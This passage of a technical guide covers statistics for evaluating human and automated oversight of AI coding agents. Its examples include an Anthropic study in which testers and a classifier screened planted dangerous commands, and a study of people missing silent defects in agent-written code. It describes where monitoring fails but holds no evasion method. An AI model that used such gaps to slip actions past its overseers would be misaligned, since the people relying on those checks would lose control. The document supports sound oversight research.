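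The average hit rate at that airport was 88%. If screeners had caught every unrealistic threat, their hit rate for the realistic ones would have been about 82%. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the system serves its purpose, but a screener who learns to look for badly placed images could score well without being good at finding real weapons.

Using real faults avoids the visible flaws of planted ones but can introduce selection bias. Anthropic took the 52 dangerous actions in its earlier classifier test from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed could not enter the set, so it may contain too many obvious ones. Evans and colleagues partly avoided this bias by including mammograms on which the original reader had missed a cancer that was visible in hindsight.

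### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment gave many people one fault each. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. The fault was a dangerous command that existed only in the text of a permission prompt, so approving it did no harm.

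The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people blocked 6 that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
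| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both judged the same commands, so the check's advantage cannot come from easier cases. The difference of 794 commands comes entirely from the 806 on which they disagreed.

The pairing also gives an estimate of how much a person would add to the check. People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, whereas the totals alone would have been consistent with any number from 0 to 116. Requiring both the check and a person to approve each command would raise the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, assuming that people behaved the same with the check in place. If people's errors had been independent of the check's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that the check missed were probably harder for people too.

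Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If the 1,053 prompts repeated a few dozen commands, the 89% depends heavily on which ones Anthropic chose.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Habit is a likely explanation for the decline, since people who have seen dozens of harmless prompts come to expect another. But Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous command was placed at random, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have included more people who approved everything quickly. Whatever the cause, the overall figure of 13.6% depends on where the commands appeared. Developers who answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day may block dangerous commands at a rate closer to the testers' late-session rate.

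The experiment is strong evidence that people in this setting missed most dangerous commands and that the check caught far more. It cannot show how well either could tell dangerous commands from safe ones, because the false-positive rate is missing for both.

The omission matters more for the check than for the people, because software can catch 89% of dangerous commands by blocking a great many safe ones as well. The earlier engineering report, from Anthropic in March 2026, gives both rates for the classifier at two stages:

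| | Dangerous actions missed | Ordinary actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

The second stage re-examines the actions the first one flags. It removes most of the false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. If the check in the August experiment also blocked only about 0.4% of ordinary actions, it caught far more of the dangerous actions than the testers did while rarely interrupting ordinary ones. But the March figures come from different cases and possibly a different version of the classifier, so combining them with the 89% would not give a reliable d′.

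The testers were also working outside their own projects. Approving a destructive command can be reasonable in a disposable environment, and developers might look harder at one that could delete their own work. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful, which would have the opposite effect. The experiment measured how its testers typically behaved, not how well a careful reviewer can do, and the March report describes switching to the classifier as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

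Anthropic was evaluating its own product, although the vendor recorded the testers' answers. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepted that the check is better than constant approval requests but noted that it would still have let 11% of the commands through.

A small change to the design would fill the largest gap. Half the testers, chosen at random, could see a harmless but unusual command at a random point, and the check could judge those commands too. The test would then measure true-positive and false-positive rates for both people and the check, without more testers. An outside group could choose the commands.

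### Approval rates are not error rates

In the August announcement, Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use and suggests that many approve by reflex. The experiment makes this plausible, but the approval rate alone can't establish it. Each of the overseers below approves 9,700 of 10,000 prompts.

| | Dangerous prompts | Dangerous prompts rejected | Harmless prompts rejected |
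|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect overseer | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Good overseer | 100 | 90 | 210 |
| Overseer who rejects at random | 100 | 3 | 297 |

If fewer than 3% of prompts were dangerous, a perfect overseer would approve more than 97%. People also reject safe commands because they have changed their minds or want the job done differently.

Anthropic contrasts the 3% of prompts that users reject with the 39% of plans they reject when Claude presents one before starting work. This shows that users are willing to push back, but not that they examine prompts too little, because they may reject a harmless plan that isn't what they wanted.

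Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The approval rate was 93% in the March report and 97% in August. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer objectionable commands, or cautious users may have stopped using manual approval. The rate also leaves out commands that users never saw. By June, 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

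### Checklists or experiments for legal compliance

In their paper on testing compliance with the AI Act, Langer and colleagues compare checklists with experiments. A checklist might ask whether overseers know that they tend to trust AI too much, have had adequate training and have a stop button. Langer and colleagues doubt that any checklist could be complete, because the requirements could cover anything from an overseer's skills to the maximum length of a shift.

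In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while evaluators recorded whether they noticed errors and intervened correctly. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it needs specialist staff, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat the test, since a software update or a change of staff could make the old result obsolete.

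Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong. For high-risk systems, it would be safer to start with a small experiment and use the checklist to look for the cause of a poor score.

They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept justifications written afterwards. A company can reduce this risk by setting a minimum true-positive rate and a maximum false-positive rate before the test.

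In its guidance *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, asks organisations to log when and why reviewers override an AI. It also suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, in which organisations deliberately give reviewers misleading information. These exercises can reveal misses, which a log of overrides leaves out.

The AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from some biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, with certain exceptions. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, both will confirm 4% if their errors are independent, but 20% if they make exactly the same mistakes. Two signatures on a form don't show which figure is closer, so an evaluator would have to plant false matches to find out.

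## Estimating error rates from few cases

An overseer who stops 14 of 20 hazards has a measured true-positive rate of 70%, but an overseer whose true rate is 50% or 85% could get the same result by chance. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. In the 1,000-case example, the 95% interval is 48% to 85% for the true-positive rate (14 of 20) and about 4% to 7% for the false-positive rate (49 of 980).

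The true-positive rate is uncertain because only 20 of the 1,000 cases required action. If the overseer reviewed another 9,000 cases that required no action, the interval for the false-positive rate would shrink to about a third of its width without changing the interval for the true-positive rate. The table shows how the true-positive interval narrows as more cases requiring action are added.

| Hazards | Hits | 95% interval for the true-positive rate | Total cases at a 2% base rate |
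|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 40% to 89% | 500 |
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% | 5,000 |
| 400 | 280 | 65% to 74% | 20,000 |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many hazards. Anthropic's March test of its command classifier also had far fewer dangerous actions than ordinary ones. The classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions (interval 9% to 30%) and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions (interval 0.3% to 0.5%). These intervals account only for chance, not for bias in how Anthropic selected the 52 actions.

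### Choosing an interval

Suppose a person intervenes in *x* of *n* cases of one kind, so the observed rate is p̂ = *x*/*n*. The textbook interval relies on the normal distribution:

p̂ ± 1.96 √[p̂(1 − p̂)/*n*]

The standard error measures how far an observed rate typically falls from the true one. It is estimated as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of cases. This estimate is unreliable in small samples. If someone catches every fault, the estimated standard error is zero and the confidence interval has no width, even if there were only a few faults.

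The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from the true rate. Solving for the two limits gives:

(*x* + 1.92)/(*n* + 3.84) ± [1.96√*n*/(*n* + 3.84)] × √[p̂(1 − p̂) + 0.96/*n*]

For 14 hits in 20, this is 0.668 ± 0.187, or 48% to 85%.

*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) compares these and several other intervals. The last column of the table is based mainly on its recommendations.

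| Interval | Result for 14 of 20 | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50% to 90% | never |
| Wilson | 48% to 85% | general use, including 40 or fewer cases |
| Jeffreys | 48% to 86% | the same, or for a Bayesian analysis |
| Agresti–Coull | 48% to 86% | more than 40 cases, for a simple formula |
| Clopper–Pearson | 46% to 88% | when the interval must never fall short of 95% |

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It uses the data to update a prior distribution, which describes what the evaluator believed before the test. The limits are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a beta distribution with parameters *x* + ½ and *n* − *x* + ½. In Excel, the lower limit is BETA.INV(0.025, *x*+0.5, *n*−*x*+0.5). The Agresti–Coull method for a 95% interval adds two interventions and two non-interventions to the data, then applies the textbook formula.

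The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval excludes a rate only if that rate would produce a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time. The interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests, so it suits a legal or contractual pass mark. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" for most other purposes.

For the 980 sound cases, the choice of method hardly matters, as the limits differ by only about 0.2 percentage points. But a large sample doesn't always make the normal interval reliable. Brown and colleagues show that when the true rate is 0.5%, this interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 cases but only 79.2% with 592.

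The sudden drop comes from people who intervene exactly once. For them, the upper limit is just above 0.5% with 591 cases and just below it with 592. At 592 cases, the interval therefore misses the true rate for everyone who intervenes once, about 15% of people. Overseers often have false-positive rates this low, so an evaluator could easily run into this problem.

### When nobody misses anything

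An overseer who catches all 10 planted faults has an observed miss rate of zero, but the true rate could be much higher. If the true miss rate is *m*, the probability of catching all *n* faults is (1 − *m*)^*n*. The largest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time satisfies:

(1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 10 faults, *m* is 26%. This one-sided limit puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. A two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval puts 2.5% on each side and has an upper limit of 31%.

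A simpler version is the "rule of three", which puts *m* at about 3/*n*. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *m*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *m*) is close to −*m* when *m* is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule for more than 30 cases. For 10 faults it gives 30%, which is a little too high.

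Eypasch and colleagues were concerned about surgeons who reported no serious complications from keyhole operations. They applied the rule of three to published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 operations or as high as 12 in 100. Those limits correspond to series of about 750 and 25 patients.

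The same equation gives the number of faults needed to show that a miss rate is below some limit *L*:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *L*), rounded up

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* uses this formula to set the number of times to check that an AI cannot pass a test question by itself. The formula also shows how hard it is to prove that an overseer has a low miss rate.

| Miss rate to rule out | Faults needed with no misses | Faults needed with one miss allowed |
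|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

A test with 59 faults and no misses allowed will also fail many good overseers. Someone with a true miss rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of passing. With 93 faults and one miss allowed, that chance rises to 76%, while someone with a true miss rate of 5% is about as likely to pass either test. The evaluator should choose the number of faults and allowed misses before testing, because adding faults after a disappointing result gives a poor overseer extra chances to pass.

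Testing more people makes it more likely that someone will catch every fault by chance. If ten overseers each have a miss rate of 5%, there is a 39% chance that at least one will catch all 59 faults. A standard remedy is to divide the accepted 5% risk of such a chance result by the number of people tested, which for ten people raises the requirement to 104 faults each. The calculations also assume that cases are independent, so 59 faults spread over six people provide weaker evidence than the total suggests if those people differ in ability.

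### Why a perfect score makes d′ infinite

The formula for d′ converts the true-positive and false-positive rates into positions on a normal distribution. No finite position has 0% or 100% of the distribution below it, so a true-positive rate of 100% or a false-positive rate of 0% gives an infinite d′. When there are few faults, even someone who sometimes misses them can easily get a perfect score. A person who catches 90% of faults on average has a 66% chance of catching all of them if there are 4, and a 12% chance if there are 20.

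Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared two common remedies:

- The log-linear correction adds 0.5 to all four cells of the table, so the true-positive rate becomes (hits + 0.5)/(hazards + 1) and the false-positive rate becomes (unnecessary interventions + 0.5)/(sound cases + 1). It applies to everyone, including people without extreme rates.
- The 1/(2N) rule changes only extreme rates. It replaces 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases of that kind.

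Either way, a perfect scorer's d′ depends on the length of the test. The table shows d′ for people who catch every fault and intervene in 49 of 980 sound cases.

| Faults, all caught | d′ with the log-linear correction | d′ with the 1/(2N) rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 3.29 |
| 20 | 3.62 | 3.60 |
| 100 | 4.22 | 4.22 |

With the log-linear correction, d′ rises by 0.70 merely because a person faced 20 faults instead of 4. An evaluator who compares a short test before training with a longer one afterwards could mistake this rise for an improvement. Values of d′ from tests of different lengths are not comparable if either test is short.

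In Hautus's simulations, the log-linear correction was usually less biased than the 1/(2N) rule. Its average estimate was always below the true d′, while the 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, prefer the 1/(2N) rule, partly because of an earlier criticism that Hautus simulated people who said "yes" unrealistically often. But Hautus also simulated people with a false-positive rate of 5%, which is plausible for an overseer. With a true d′ of 3 and 100 trials, the average estimate was 2.98 with the log-linear correction and 3.12 with the 1/(2N) rule. The log-linear correction therefore seems the better default for oversight, although a conclusion is worth checking with both.

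Leaving out people with perfect scores is worse than correcting their scores. *The sampling distribution of d'* (Miller, 1996) calculates the average results exactly. With a true d′ of 3 and 16 cases of each kind, excluding extreme results lowers the average d′ to 2.65, while the 1/(2N) rule gives 3.01. Confidence ratings avoid much of the problem, because an evaluator can use cutoffs at which the person made some errors.

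Test length also affects averages over people whose performance is far from perfect. The table gives Miller's figures, calculated with the 1/(2N) rule, for people with no preference for either answer.

| Cases of each kind | Average estimate, true d′ of 2 | Average estimate, true d′ of 3 | Average estimate, true d′ of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.04 | 2.64 | 2.93 |
| 16 | 2.13 | 3.01 | 3.48 |
| 32 | 2.08 | 3.14 | 3.88 |
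| 128 | 2.02 | 3.05 | 4.12 |

A short test can raise or lower the average d′. It can lower the average because it limits the highest possible d′, and raise it because, below that limit, a lucky extra hit increases d′ by more than an unlucky miss reduces it. Miller simulated experiments with 40 people of identical ability, half of whom judged 20 cases of each kind while the other half judged 80 of each. The group with the shorter test scored significantly higher in 8.8% of the experiments, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance.

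### The standard error of d′

An approximate formula from Gourevitch and Galanter (1967) gives the variance of d′, which is the square of its standard error. If *H* is the true-positive rate and *F* the false-positive rate:

variance of d′ ≈ *H*(1 − *H*)/[hazards × φ(z(*H*))²] + *F*(1 − *F*)/[sound cases × φ(z(*F*))²]

Here φ is the height of the normal curve at the given point. For the overseer in the 1,000-case example, the two terms are 0.087 and 0.005, and their total is 0.091. The standard error is therefore 0.30, and the 95% interval for d′ is 2.17 ± 0.59, or about 1.6 to 2.8. The 20 hazards account for 95% of the variance, so reviewing more sound cases would barely narrow the interval.

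The standard error of the criterion is half as large, at 0.15, which gives an interval of about 0.3 to 0.9. The data are therefore enough to conclude that this overseer is somewhat reluctant to intervene, but not to estimate precisely how well the overseer can recognise hazards.

Miller found that intervals from this formula are quite accurate with at least 50 to 100 trials of each kind. With fewer trials, he recommends calculating d′ for every possible combination of hits and unnecessary interventions and weighting each value by its probability. For the same overseer, this method gives a standard error of about 0.32, so the formula slightly underestimates it.

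The approximation can also be far too high. For a true d′ of 4 and 32 cases of each kind, it gives a variance of 0.48, four times the 0.12 from Miller's method. Suero and colleagues found similar overestimates when they calculated the variance from observed rates, as an evaluator has to, and they recommend Miller's method. Many estimates are close together only because perfect scores all receive the same corrected value, so the smaller variance doesn't mean that such a test is precise.

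### Uncertainty in the predictive value

When all 1,000 cases come from real work, the positive predictive value is simply the proportion of interventions that were justified. For the overseer, that is 14 of 63, or 22%, with a Wilson interval of 14% to 34%.

If the true-positive and false-positive rates come from a test with planted faults, the evaluator has to combine them with a separate estimate of the base rate, and all three are uncertain. Mercaldo, Zhou and Lau (2005), in *Confidence Intervals for Predictive Values Using Data from a Case Control Study*, compare several intervals for medical tests, including one that uses the logarithm of the odds. They treat the base rate as known, so their intervals cover only the uncertainty in the other two rates. The logit method is easy to extend to an uncertain base rate, because the odds that an intervention is justified are the base-rate odds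 multiplied by *H*/*F*, so the separate variances add up once we take logarithms. If the base rate *p* comes from a random audit of *m* past cases:

variance of the log odds ≈ (1 − *H*)/hits + (1 − *F*)/unnecessary interventions + 1/[*m* *p*(1 − *p*)]

In the earlier example, an overseer who intervened in 70 of 100 planted faults and 5 of 100 sound cases had a predictive value of 12% at a base rate of 1%. Suppose that base rate comes from an audit of 500 past cases, 5 of which required action.

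| Sources of uncertainty included | 95% interval for the predictive value |
|---|---|
| True-positive rate only | 11% to 14% |
| True-positive and false-positive rates | 6% to 25% |
| Both rates and the base rate | 4% to 33% |

Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 5 unnecessary interventions in the test and 5 hazards in the audit. The 100 planted faults contribute almost none. If the test had 1,000 sound cases and the person intervened in 50, the full interval would narrow to 5–26%. About 90% of the remaining variance would then come from the base rate, so a larger audit would be more useful than a longer test.

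The formula fails when there are no unnecessary interventions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a real case like this. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder she tested positive for affects about 1 baby in 250,000, and the test detects nearly every case.

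| False-positive rate used | Probability that the baby has the disorder |
|---|---|
| 0, the observed rate | 100% |
| 1 in 14,000, an estimate that includes expert opinion | 5% |
| 3 in 13,000, from the rule of three | 2% |

The rule of three assumes the highest plausible false-positive rate. A higher false-positive rate makes the disorder less likely after a positive test, so using the rule understates the danger to the baby, even though it seems cautious. Similarly, an evaluator who uses the upper limit for an overseer's false-positive rate will understate how often the overseer's interventions are justified. To predict a single case, Winkler and colleagues recommend using the average of the possible false-positive rates, weighted by their probability.

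### Borrowing strength from other people

A perfect score on 10 faults is weaker evidence of a low miss rate if most overseers miss 30% of such faults. A hierarchical Bayesian model accounts for this by treating each person's miss rate as a draw from a distribution for the whole group, and estimating the individual rates and that distribution together from the same data. Individual estimates move towards the group average, and move further for people who faced fewer faults.

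A beta distribution makes the calculation simple. As Winkler and colleagues explain, a beta prior with parameters *a* and *b* is equivalent to having already seen *a* events in *a* + *b* cases. After a test, a person's estimated miss rate is:

(*a* + misses)/(*a* + *b* + faults)

If the group's average miss rate is 30% and the prior is worth 10 faults, then *a* is 3 and *b* is 7. Someone with no misses in 10 faults gets an estimate of 3/20, or 15%. The prior can also change rankings, because a few faults are weak evidence. A person who missed 2 of 4 faults has a higher observed rate (50%) than one who missed 9 of 20 (45%), but a lower estimate (36% compared with 40%).

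The strength of the prior, *a* + *b*, reflects how similar people's error rates are. A model estimates it by comparing the spread of scores with the spread that chance alone would cause. If every overseer had a true miss rate of 30%, the standard deviation of the number of misses on a 10-fault test would be 1.4.

| Strength of the prior, in faults | Standard deviation of misses in 10 faults | Estimate for 0 misses in 10 | Estimate for 6 misses in 10 | Estimate for 60 misses in 100 |
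|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 5% | 55% | 59% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 15% | 45% | 57% |
| 40 | 1.6 | 24% | 36% | 51% |

With only 12 overseers, the observed standard deviation would typically be off by about 0.4, so the evaluator could hardly distinguish a strength of 10 from one of 40. The result would then depend largely on what the evaluator had assumed before the test about how much abilities vary. For the person with no misses, this assumption alone could change the estimated miss rate from 15% to 24%. The assumption matters much less with 100 faults per person.

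Supposedly neutral priors can still give different limits when there are few cases. For a person with no misses in 10 faults, a uniform prior, which treats every miss rate as equally likely, gives a 95% upper limit of 24% on the miss rate, while the Jeffreys prior gives 17%.

Winkler and colleagues argue for using real information instead, but their main example shows that this can also go wrong. A contrast agent used in medical scans causes serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. They choose a prior with an average of 0.15% and as much weight as data from 28 patients, and the estimated risk falls to 0.022%. Yet an agent as risky as the old one would have a 78% chance of causing no reactions in 167 patients. The data are therefore weak evidence of any improvement, and most of the sevenfold fall comes from the shape of the prior, which puts most of its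 probability on risks very close to zero. A prior with the same average but as much weight as data from 1,000 patients would give an estimate of 0.13%.

Evaluators can also use hierarchical models to estimate d′ and the criterion. The group distribution keeps a perfect scorer's d′ finite without a separate correction, though the value still depends on the prior. These models work best when there is no known reason to expect some people to do better than others, so trainees and experts should have separate averages. They are better for estimating typical performance than for finding rare exceptions, because they pull the estimate for someone who has stopped paying attention toward the group average. When events are few, it is safest to report each person's raw counts next to the model's estimates and to repeat the analysis with a weaker and a stronger prior.

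## Comparing groups and conditions in small studies

Most studies of oversight compare groups or conditions, such as two alarm designs or decisions before and after a failure. The total number of decisions often overstates the evidence, because many of them come from the same people and the same tasks. *Looks Fine to Me*, the October 2026 study of people overseeing a coding agent, is a good example because its researchers checked their results with some care and published enough figures for others to check them further.

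### Thirty-six people and six silent defects

Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. An AI agent wrote one function per task, which participants could read, edit and run. The code had to pass an automatic check, which participants knew tested only basic functionality. In each round, one of the agent's functions was correct, one had a silent defect but passed the check, and one had a visible defect and failed it. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had done.

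One silent-defect task has no result because the participant did no work on it. Of the other 71 silent defects, participants fixed 28, or 39%.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | merges back-to-back classes that don't overlap | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Attendance | drops people who attend several classes | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Equipment | keeps a machine's first reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 (33%) |
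| Waitlist | keeps a person's first-listed request instead of their earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Tags | treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Billing | ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) |

In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. But a targeted check produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 tasks, and participants misread that evidence in 5 of them.

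All 72 tasks with correct code had usable outcomes, but the paper doesn't report how often participants broke that code or wrongly called it faulty. The study therefore has a true-positive rate but no false-positive rate or d′, so we can't tell whether the improvement from 28% to 51% between rounds came from participants getting better at finding defects or just becoming more suspicious. One participant said that the first-round results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions".

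### Did a visible failure make people more careful?

In the study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful, but only briefly.

Twelve people produced the 24 results and six people produced the 11. A test that treated every task as independent gave a p-value of 0.023, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups did not really differ. The researchers relied instead on a permutation test by person, which gave 0.046. An exact test of this kind keeps each person's results together and recalculates the difference for all 18,564 ways of choosing 6 people from 18. The researchers also adjusted for task difficulty (p = 0.020) and described the result as suggestive rather than conclusive.

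The published figures are consistent only if the 12 should be 13. With 12, participants would have fixed 13 of the 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure, or 37%, but the paper reports 40%. The task-level p-value would also be 0.027 instead of 0.023. A difference of one defect matters little here, but the corrected count allows a more detailed breakdown. The table assumes that the tasks in each set always came in the same order, which the paper implies but doesn't state.

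| Position of the silent defect in the round | Tasks | People | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, before the visible failure | Conflicts, Tags | 12 | 7 of 24 (29%) |
| Second, before the visible failure | Billing, Attendance | 6 | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Second, just after the visible failure | Billing, Attendance | 6 | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Third, just after the visible failure | Equipment, Waitlist | 6 | 8 of 12 (67%) |
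| Third, with a correct task in between | Equipment, Waitlist | 6 | 1 of 11 (9%) |

The last two rows cover the same tasks, so harder tasks can't explain the contrast between them. But there is no sign in Billing and Attendance that a visible failure helped. People fixed slightly fewer defects there if they had just seen a failure than if they had not yet seen one in that round. If a failure made people careful only briefly, they should afterwards have returned to roughly the overall rate of 39%, but they fell to 9%.

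The finding therefore depends on six people who did unusually badly. Skill could be part of the reason, since participants who called themselves beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. The paper describes no adjustment for skill in this comparison. If the six had fixed one more defect, the task-level p-value would have risen from 0.023 to about 0.07.

In the broader comparison, participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after. Even if all the tasks were independent, the 95% interval for this difference would run from about 22 percentage points lower after the failure to 24 points higher. The comparison is also less clear because everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first round before starting the second.

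### Several decisions from the same person

Two decisions by one person usually resemble each other more than decisions by two different people. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2019), in *Power contours*, give the variance of people's average scores when each person completes *k* trials:

variance of people's averages = σ_b² + σ_w²/*k*

Here σ_b is the standard deviation between people's true averages, and σ_w is the standard deviation of one person's responses from trial to trial. More trials shrink only the second term. Dividing this variance by the value it would have if all responses were independent gives the design effect:

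design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²)

The correlation ρ is 0 if people don't differ and 1 if each person always responds the same way. Dividing the number of decisions by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent decisions. If ρ is 0.1, 12 people who make 100 decisions each provide only as much information about the average person as 110 independent decisions.

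With two silent defects per person, the design effect in *Looks Fine to Me* cannot exceed 2, and it was probably much closer to 1. Of the 35 participants, 16 fixed exactly one defect, and the totals imply that 6 fixed both and 13 fixed neither. About 17 would have fixed exactly one if each person's two results were independent. This suggests a within-person correlation (ρ) of about 0.05, though with so few participants the true value could easily be 0.3. The person-level test is still better because it doesn't require knowing ρ.

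### Tasks are a sample too

An evaluator normally wants to know how people handle silent defects in general, not just these six. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, explain that when researchers want to generalize like this, the words, faces or other items in an experiment are a sample, just as the participants are. Researchers who average over the items and treat only the participants as a sample get too many false positives in their statistical tests, and their findings may not hold for new items.

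If *N* people respond to *M* tasks, the variance of the overall average is roughly:

(variance between people)/*N* + (variance between tasks)/*M* + (remaining variance)/(number of responses)

Recruiting more people does not change the middle term. In the coding study, treating all 71 results as independent gives a 95% interval of 29% to 51% for the share of silent defects that people fix. Treating the six tasks' rates as a sample of six gives 15% to 64%. The narrower interval applies to these six defects, while the wider one better reflects the uncertainty about defects of this general kind. But the wider interval assumes that the six are typical of that kind, which nobody can check from the data.

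Comparisons between conditions are more reliable if every task appears equally often in each condition, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. The remaining problem is that a condition, such as a new display, may help with some tasks more than others. If the conditions use different tasks, differences in difficulty don't cancel out, and the effect of one hard task can be mistaken for an effect of the condition.

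Some researchers run one analysis by person and another by item, and accept a result if both are significant. According to *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, this is better than ignoring the items but still gives more false positives than it should. A single model that includes both people and items fixes this.

### Mixed models

A mixed model is a hierarchical model that can allow for differences between cases as well as between people. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, show how to set one up so that its coefficients are signal-detection measures. For person *i* and case *j*:

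probability of intervening = Φ(β₀ + β₁*x* + u_i + v_i*x* + w_j)

Φ reverses the z function, turning a position on the normal distribution into a probability. *x* is +½ if the case requires action and −½ if it does not. u_i and v_i describe how person *i* differs from the average in readiness to act and in ability, and w_j describes how readily people intervene in case *j*.

For an average person and case, z(true-positive rate) is β₀ + β₁/2 and z(false-positive rate) is β₀ − β₁/2. Subtracting one from the other gives β₁, and averaging them gives β₀. So:

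d′ = β₁ and c = −β₀

For the overseer in the 1,000-case example, β₁ would be 2.17 and β₀ would be −0.56. To compare two groups, the evaluator adds β₂*g* + β₃*gx* to the model, where *g* is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. The groups then differ by β₃ in d′ and by −β₂ in the criterion. In the R package lme4, the formula is `intervened ~ x * g + (x | person) + (1 | case)` with a probit link.

In Zloteanu and Vuorre's example, 106 simulated people each judge whether the speakers in 40 videos are lying. The estimate of d′ is 0.00, with a 95% interval of −0.35 to 0.38. If all 4,240 judgments were independent, the interval would be only about ±0.08.

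A logistic mixed model works similarly but measures effects in log odds. Its coefficients are typically about 1.7 times as large as those of the probit model, so they can't be read directly as d′. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice, fitted such a model to 3,840 responses. The standard deviation in log odds was 0.93 between the listings that people judged and practically zero between people. An analysis that allowed only for differences between people would have missed nearly all of this variation.

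Six tasks are too few to show much about how results vary between tasks. *Looks Fine to Me* included each task as a separate predictor when comparing the rounds, and allowed for repeated results from the same person. This is a reasonable approach with so few tasks. The improvement in fixing defects remained significant (p = 0.009), though the paper acknowledges that its overall findings are specific to the defects chosen.

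### Why pooling people distorts d′

Pooling people who have different criteria lowers d′, as in the earlier example of overseers A and B. If everyone has the same d′ but their criteria vary with a standard deviation of *s*, the pooled value is:

pooled d′ = d′/√(1 + *s*²)

Suppose two teams both have a d′ of 2. One team has trained together, so its members' criteria vary little (*s* = 0.2), while the other team's vary a lot (*s* = 0.8). Pooling gives a d′ of 1.96 for the first team and 1.56 for the second, so an evaluator would wrongly conclude that the first team is better at spotting hazards. Collecting more data doesn't remove this error, because it comes from the pooling.

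Pooling can also exaggerate d′ if people see different mixes of cases. If A, the more reluctant overseer, sees 900 sound cases and 100 hazards, and B sees 100 sound cases and 900 hazards, the pooled d′ is 2.70 instead of 2.17. A mixed model avoids both problems, even if each person has seen too few cases to estimate a separate d′.

### What six people per group can detect

Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To reach that when two groups differ by *D* standard deviations, each group needs about 16/*D*² people, or slightly more if the groups are very small. The table applies to studies that compare two separate groups using one score per person.

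| People per group | Difference detected 80% of the time | Smallest observed difference that is significant | Chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.80 | 1.29 | 12% |
| 12 | 1.20 | 0.85 | 22% |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 34% |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 70% |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 94% |

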